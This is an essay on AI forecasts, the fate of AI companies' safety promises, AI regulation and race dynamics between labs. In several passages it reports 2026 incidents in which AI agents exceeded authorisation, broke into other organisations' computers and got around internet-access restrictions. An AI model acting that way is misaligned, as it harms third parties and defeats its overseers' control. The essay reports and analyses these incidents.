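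The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, published newer figures in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026). The median expert gave 2050 as the date for general AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These dates are hard to compare because the definitions differ on which kinds of work count, and today's AI is uneven across kinds of work. The institute counts only occupations that are mainly not physical, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical work such as cleaning. Bostrom's definition covered most professions, including physical ones, and he and Müller later regretted not saying whether "most" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. A system that could do all office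 work might therefore count as general AI for one group of experts but not for another.

The experts disagree even about single, well-defined events. In 2025 the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the panel said at least 81 per cent, and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems, so mathematicians may be able to settle that question long before 2040.

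OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to AI Impacts, the median researcher in 2016 gave AI an even chance of doing that job within 50 years, or by about 2066. OpenAI may miss its target, and it has commercial reasons to be optimistic. But nobody, including these researchers, has a track record of predicting general AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

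### Whether systems would escape control

The AAAI's 2009 panel, chaired by Horvitz and Selman, doubted that intelligent machines would escape human control on a large scale. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things they were not authorised to do. In some of the reported cases, agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

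The panel's forecast was about loss of control on a much larger scale, and it still stands because the companies found out what their agents had done and were able to stop them. But the comfort that the panel's members drew from it has not lasted. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while working on a task is pursuing a purpose by means that its makers would have forbidden. This is roughly what Wiener and Omohundro warned about, and an agent does not need to be a general AI to do it.

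Etzioni gave a different reason for calm, arguing that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). He was right that a machine can be intelligent without being autonomous, as a chess program is. But keeping the two separate was a design choice, and companies have since worked hard to give their most intelligent systems autonomy because customers will pay for an assistant that can finish a job alone.

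The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable machine could keep control from people trying to take it back. An agent may break a rule to finish a task without being able to plan for months to avoid being switched off. Estimates of the larger danger still differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives Yampolskiy's estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI as 99 per cent and LeCun's as effectively zero. The incidents undermine low estimates that relied on machines staying within their instructions. A company's success in stopping today's agents is also poor evidence about whether it could stop agents that understand their overseers better, and nobody knows how capable an agent would have to be before the same methods failed.

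## Company promises of 2014 to 2016 and what became of them

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their agents voluntarily in 2026. Three promises made between 2014 and 2016 are now old enough to show how far the public can rely on such choices: an ethics board for DeepMind, a laboratory at OpenAI that did not need to make money, and a partnership of large technology companies.

### DeepMind's ethics board

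Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. According to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, the companies did not confirm this when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it from a leak to a technology news site. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who was not privy to the negotiations, believed that Google had not made the highest offer and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board.

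More of the terms came out in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in the magazine *1843*, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and the board was to have sole control of any general AI that DeepMind built. The magazine relied on an unnamed person for its account of the contract, and neither company has published the text.

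If the account is accurate, Google had agreed to give up control of what might be the most valuable product ever made. But a contract is binding because the other party can sue, and after the sale Google owned the company that would have had to sue it. The founders could object or resign, but outsiders could not enforce a document they had never seen.

Outsiders could not find out who sat on DeepMind's promised board. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis told The Guardian that the board had met and was mainly educating its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet. A year later DeepMind still would not name them. It started a research unit on ethics and society in October 2017, but Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) notes that this was not the promised board. Nick Bostrom defended the quiet on the grounds that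 a board meant for long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly. That is a good reason to take time, but not to withhold the members' names, which the AI company Lucid had published for its own board.

DeepMind handled its work with British hospitals differently. It appointed a separate panel of unpaid outsiders, including the editor of *The Lancet*, who were free to criticise the company in public. Their 2018 report warned that DeepMind's position could give it excessive monopoly power. That November DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google. The panel came to an end, and its members had no power to keep it going.

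DeepMind's managers meanwhile tried to loosen Google's control over the whole laboratory. Their talks with Google covered a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google, which had been funding the loss-making laboratory, ended the talks in April 2021. From then on, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

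The 2014 board may have given useful advice in private, but there is no public record of it stopping or changing a project. The bid for independence suggests that DeepMind's managers did not think the original agreement protected them enough.

### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that aimed to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders argued that they could focus better on doing good without financial obligations. They said they would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage researchers to publish. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

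The announcement also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduces this original text, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes it. The version now on OpenAI's website says only "as possible". The word "safely" allowed OpenAI to withhold a dangerous model without contradicting its founding statement.

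Most of these promises were too vague to enforce. Strongly encouraging its researchers to publish did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Its non-profit status was enforceable, because American law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't. For OpenAI, these were the attorneys general of Delaware, where its founders had registered it, and California, where it operated.

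The donors did not keep their commitment either. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, perhaps a seventh of the promised billion in total. By 2019 it had decided that it needed billions for computing power and staff. OpenAI said that no existing legal structure suited it, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors' returns were limited, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. The first investors' limit was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before the non-profit received any of the excess. OpenAI now needed to generate a financial return, although the non-profit's board was still in charge.

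In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the laboratory would have been worth very little without its staff.

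A year later OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would give up control. It withdrew that part of the plan after talks with the two attorneys general. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Charity law had preserved the non-profit's control, but the limits on investors' returns were gone, and with them the freedom from financial pressure that was the reason for having a non-profit.

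Musk, who had become a competitor through his company xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. He sought Altman's removal, a reversal of the restructuring, and damages that The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts at $150 billion and SFist at $79 billion to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm.

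On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so much depended on whether he should have known of the change by 2021. He testified that he had only suspected it until 2023, and that suspecting somebody of planning to steal a car is different from seeing it stolen. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, leaving only an antitrust question open. Musk said that he would appeal.

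The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise, but the case shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company gives up in stages. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the charity was still in control and that returns were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, it was too late for the donor in this case to sue over it.

### The Partnership on AI

The companies committed themselves to less in the third promise. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit organisation to discuss the effects of AI and work out good practice. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, hoped for new models of "collaboration, and accountability". Apple joined a few months later, and the partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* list it as a founder. The companies pledged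 an undisclosed sum for several years. Eric Horvitz, one of the first two chairs, promised in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* that the organisation would be "fiercely independent". In 2017 the partnership gave six board seats to people from non-profit groups.

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out eight principles that members say they "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Members favour AI that people can understand, oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions, and accept that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people. A member accused of breaking a tenet could reply that it had tried to keep it, and the document contains no complaints procedure or penalty.

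Face recognition was an early test of the companies' promises. The software misidentified darker-skinned people more often, and police forces were buying it. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reports that the partnership, which all three had helped found, had only published an educational guide to the technology and took no position on a ban. The companies were responding to the protests, and perhaps to years of outside research on the software's errors. There is no sign that the partnership's tenets had much influence on their decisions.

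Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October after about a year as a member. It wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It wanted an outright ban on face recognition for mass surveillance, which PAI was never likely to support because it also represented companies that sold the technology. This is the account of one disappointed member, but Access Now had observed the companies from inside the organisation.

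The partnership has still produced useful work. In 2019 it published a report on the kind of court software ProPublica had examined, which listed ten conditions such software should meet and found serious shortcomings in existing tools. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI failures. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists guidance on collecting demographic data, a study of how companies document their models, and an analysis of how 18 organisations applied its framework for AI-generated media. The last of these comes closest to accountability, because the organisations have to describe particular cases.

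Companies provided 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropists the rest. Its partners include Google, Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or xAI. The companies have kept this promise better than the other two, largely because they promised a place to talk and write guidance, and they built one.

### Pledges dropped and training paused

Companies later made more specific promises. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to design AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the work, so it may have been unable to take on the whole contract even without the pledge. In February 2025 Google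 removed the pledge. Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, explained the new principles with another executive, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", February 2026). This exception applies when a promise to stop matters most, because a company is most tempted to take risks when rivals are close behind.

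OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, already required safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model with "Critical" abilities. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking. Reuters (August 2026), in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra", reports that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI wrote the rule before knowing which model the rule would delay, and appears to have followed it.

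More pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 18 August OpenAI said it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks ("OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", Axios, August 2026). In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", Reuters, September 2026).

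These decisions were expensive for a company that sells access to its latest models, so they are hard to dismiss as public relations, but it is less clear that a promise caused them. OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, which gave it reason to fear lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) explains that Anthropic, which disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause about six months earlier. Fear of another accident may have been enough to make both companies act.

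A promise can be shown to have changed a company's conduct only if it was specific enough to break and was made before the company knew what it would have to give up to keep it. The company must also have acted against its commercial interest in a way it would not have otherwise. Strong evidence would be minutes or emails showing that managers proposed to go ahead but gave way because of the promise, or a rival that had the same problem but no such promise and carried on. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon contract and OpenAI's August pause on Astra partly meet this standard, but outsiders have mostly had to take the companies' word for their reasons. DeepMind's board cannot meet it while its decisions are secret.

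### What a law adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (Associated Press, September 2026). An auditor would fill a gap, because someone other than the company could check whether a pause had happened. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome report would break its promise but not the law. The end of DeepMind's health panel shows how easily a company can stop oversight that it set up itself.

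Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about what it does, so some public promises may bind companies more than they intend. In 2011 the commission accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched its social network Buzz. Google settled and had to accept outside privacy audits for 20 years. The next year it paid $22.5 million for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser, in violation of that settlement. Enforcement works best when a promise is about a particular act, such as not using people's email contacts without permission, and it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to benefit humanity.

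California went further with a law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A somewhat similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. California's law does not require outside audits. An earlier bill would have required them, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

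The accord provides for auditors but no penalties, while California has penalties but does not require auditors. A law with both would be stronger than either, since a penalty deters little if nobody can detect the violation. The size of the penalty also matters. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year ("ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO", August 2026), or $1 million about every 13 minutes. A $1 million fine would matter mainly because of the publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

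California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not prevent this. The law can hold a company to its current promises, but each company writes its own framework and may rewrite it, provided that it publishes any important change and the reasons within 30 days.

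## Whether the warnings slowed AI development or hastened it

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took the warnings about general AI seriously, and all set out to build it. The people who gave the warnings can therefore be accused of drawing money and talent into building it, because they described general AI as near enough to plan for and powerful enough to decide the future, which made it sound like the most important thing anyone could build. Sam Altman made a similar point more cheerfully on Twitter in February 2023, writing that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI.

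It is fairly easy to show that the warnings led a few people to start or fund AI laboratories, but much harder to show that this brought advanced AI sooner.

### How DeepMind found its first investors

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk on building general AI at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Yudkowsky introduced the two men, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Hassabis had planned to talk about chess, because he had been one of the world's best players under 14 and knew that Thiel loved the game. Thiel and his fund put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn says in the discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan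 Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he missed the first round, invested later and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

The institute clearly helped DeepMind find money, but its warnings may not have been why Thiel invested. He had said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. Hassabis might have done just as well at a conference of enthusiasts who never mentioned danger.

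Elon Musk's case better supports the charge that the warnings hastened AI development. Around 2012 he told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, Metz and colleagues write, and the warning led him to invest in DeepMind soon afterwards to be closer to the technology.

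### A rival to Google

Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, show how the next laboratory began. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

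A month later Altman sent Musk a plan, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. Five governors, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Altman also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

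Both men had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the year before these emails, so they certainly knew the institutes' argument. They concluded from it, as Bostrom had not, that if nobody could stop general AI, the important question was who would own it.

A well-known story traces OpenAI to a quarrel at Musk's birthday party, where Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Metz and colleagues date the party to July 2015. Altman had already sent his plan by then, so the quarrel may have strengthened Musk's resolve but cannot have started the project. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, which would make it a possible cause. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Musk, who had a stake in the verdict, testified at the 2026 trial that Page had once told him human extinction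 would be fine as long as AI survived.

Distrust also shaped what came next. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In September 2017 his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but had begun to fear that Musk might too. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other researchers, unhappy with OpenAI's commercial direction, founded Anthropic, which in 2023 accepted $2 billion from Google, the company OpenAI had set out to rival.

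### What would have happened anyway

The strongest evidence against the charge comes from the autumn of 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at Toronto published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They instead held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. By the end of the year, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

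Nothing suggests that Baidu or Microsoft bid because of anything Yudkowsky had written. Deep learning worked, and gamers had already paid for the development of the chips it ran on, so large companies would have invested in it even if the institutes had never existed.

But these companies mostly wanted better speech recognition, photo search and advertising, and hardly any of them called general AI their goal. Altman has said that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it (Fortune, 2025). The remark flatters him, but it fits the record. Google researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI then trained increasingly large versions of it on text. When ChatGPT became popular, Google hurried to release its own chatbot. The warnings therefore probably had little to do with the first boom in deep learning, though they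 may have contributed a good deal to the later rush towards very large, general models.

The same warnings also led to most of the early research on AI safety, and it is hard to say whether some of that research slowed AI development or hastened it. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Amodei, Paul Christiano and Shane Legg, published a way to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They meant to make AI safer by giving machines goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that only continued a text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions and was much easier to sell.

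Examples of slowing are few and small. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic described in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks.

No one can observe how AI would have developed without warnings about general AI if chips and data had improved on the same schedule. Measuring how far laboratories with no ties to the warnings trailed DeepMind and OpenAI on each major advance would narrow the range of answers. If Facebook and Baidu were never more than six months behind, the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI might have brought advances forward by only about that much. This would be a low estimate, because the followers could copy methods from the leaders' papers.

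The test would also have to establish what the people would have worked on, and where the money would have gone, without the warnings. Sutskever left Google for OpenAI, so he would have worked on deep learning anyway. Thiel's £1.4 million might not have gone to AI at all. The test would have to count the safety research too. If the warnings brought general AI forward by three years but a reliable safety method forward by eight, they did more good than harm by the standard of differential technological development.

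On the available evidence, the warnings sped up AI development more than they slowed it, but the net effect could be a few months or several years.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A new laboratory can add to the danger even if it does not change when advanced AI arrives, because its rivals may take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described this effect with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI was founded.

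In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to its safety level *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

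When every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins. Its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which Armstrong and colleagues call *Δ*:

*s* = *Δ*/*e* if the lead is smaller than *e*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.3. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster, while the runner-up chooses 0.3. Both score 0.9, and under the model's rules the more capable team wins the tie.

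The runner-up has no reason to lower its safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it cuts its safety slightly to get in front, it can expect slightly less than 0.3. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up could have won with a level just under 0.4, for a higher payoff than the 0.35 it would expect from losing. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it.

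Enmity between teams greatly increases the risk. If each of these two teams considered the other's success as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the risk would rise to 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader could be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

By this reasoning, founding OpenAI as a rival to Google was a mistake, since it added a team whose founders badly wanted Google not to win. With *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 and all capabilities known, the average risk of disaster is 42 per cent for two teams and 53 per cent for three. But in the model, any two teams in the same position are equally careful, and neither would put the finished AI to worse use. Altman and Musk believed that Google would be the wrong owner, and if they were right, a rival might have been worth some extra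 risk.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Friendly rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.2, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
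| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 35% |

Suppose a team knows nothing about where its bitter rival stands. The rival could be anywhere in a wide range, so cutting safety by 0.01 raises the team's chance of winning by only about 0.005. The cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.005. Since these effects cancel out, the team does not cut safety.

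A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners on safety if it is weak, because it would otherwise seldom win. A strong team stays fairly careful and usually wins, so the risk is highest when both teams are weak. If both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, even two very capable teams become dangerous when they are closely matched. A team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. Teams with no information cannot tell that the race is close, so they do not cut safety in response.

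Among friendly rivals, full information is safer than partial information. When these teams can see each other's progress, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. A team that knows only that it is weak, and not how its rivals are doing, cuts corners whether or not it is ahead.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That changed as results came in. When DeepMind's Go program beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected, every competitor learned something about DeepMind and its method.

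In the model, however, the information is about capability, and the teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. Real teams did not know this, so a warning could make a careless team more careful. A warning that whoever builds general AI first will decide the future may also make losing seem intolerable, which is equivalent to raising *e* in the model.

The result also assumes that there is a single prize, that developers choose how safe to be only once, without bargaining or reacting to one another, and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In the later model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a disaster harms only the developer who ignored safety, so each developer has a selfish reason to be careful but no reason to fear its rivals' carelessness.

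The advice about secrecy changes when a model lets teams react to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and the danger depends on how far the leading system has passed a safety threshold. The firms race when the hazard is low, but when it is high they can both hold back without either having a reason to break away. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. A firm that cannot see whether its rival has slowed down has less reason to slow down itself. Armstrong and colleagues had warned in a 2013 footnote that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.
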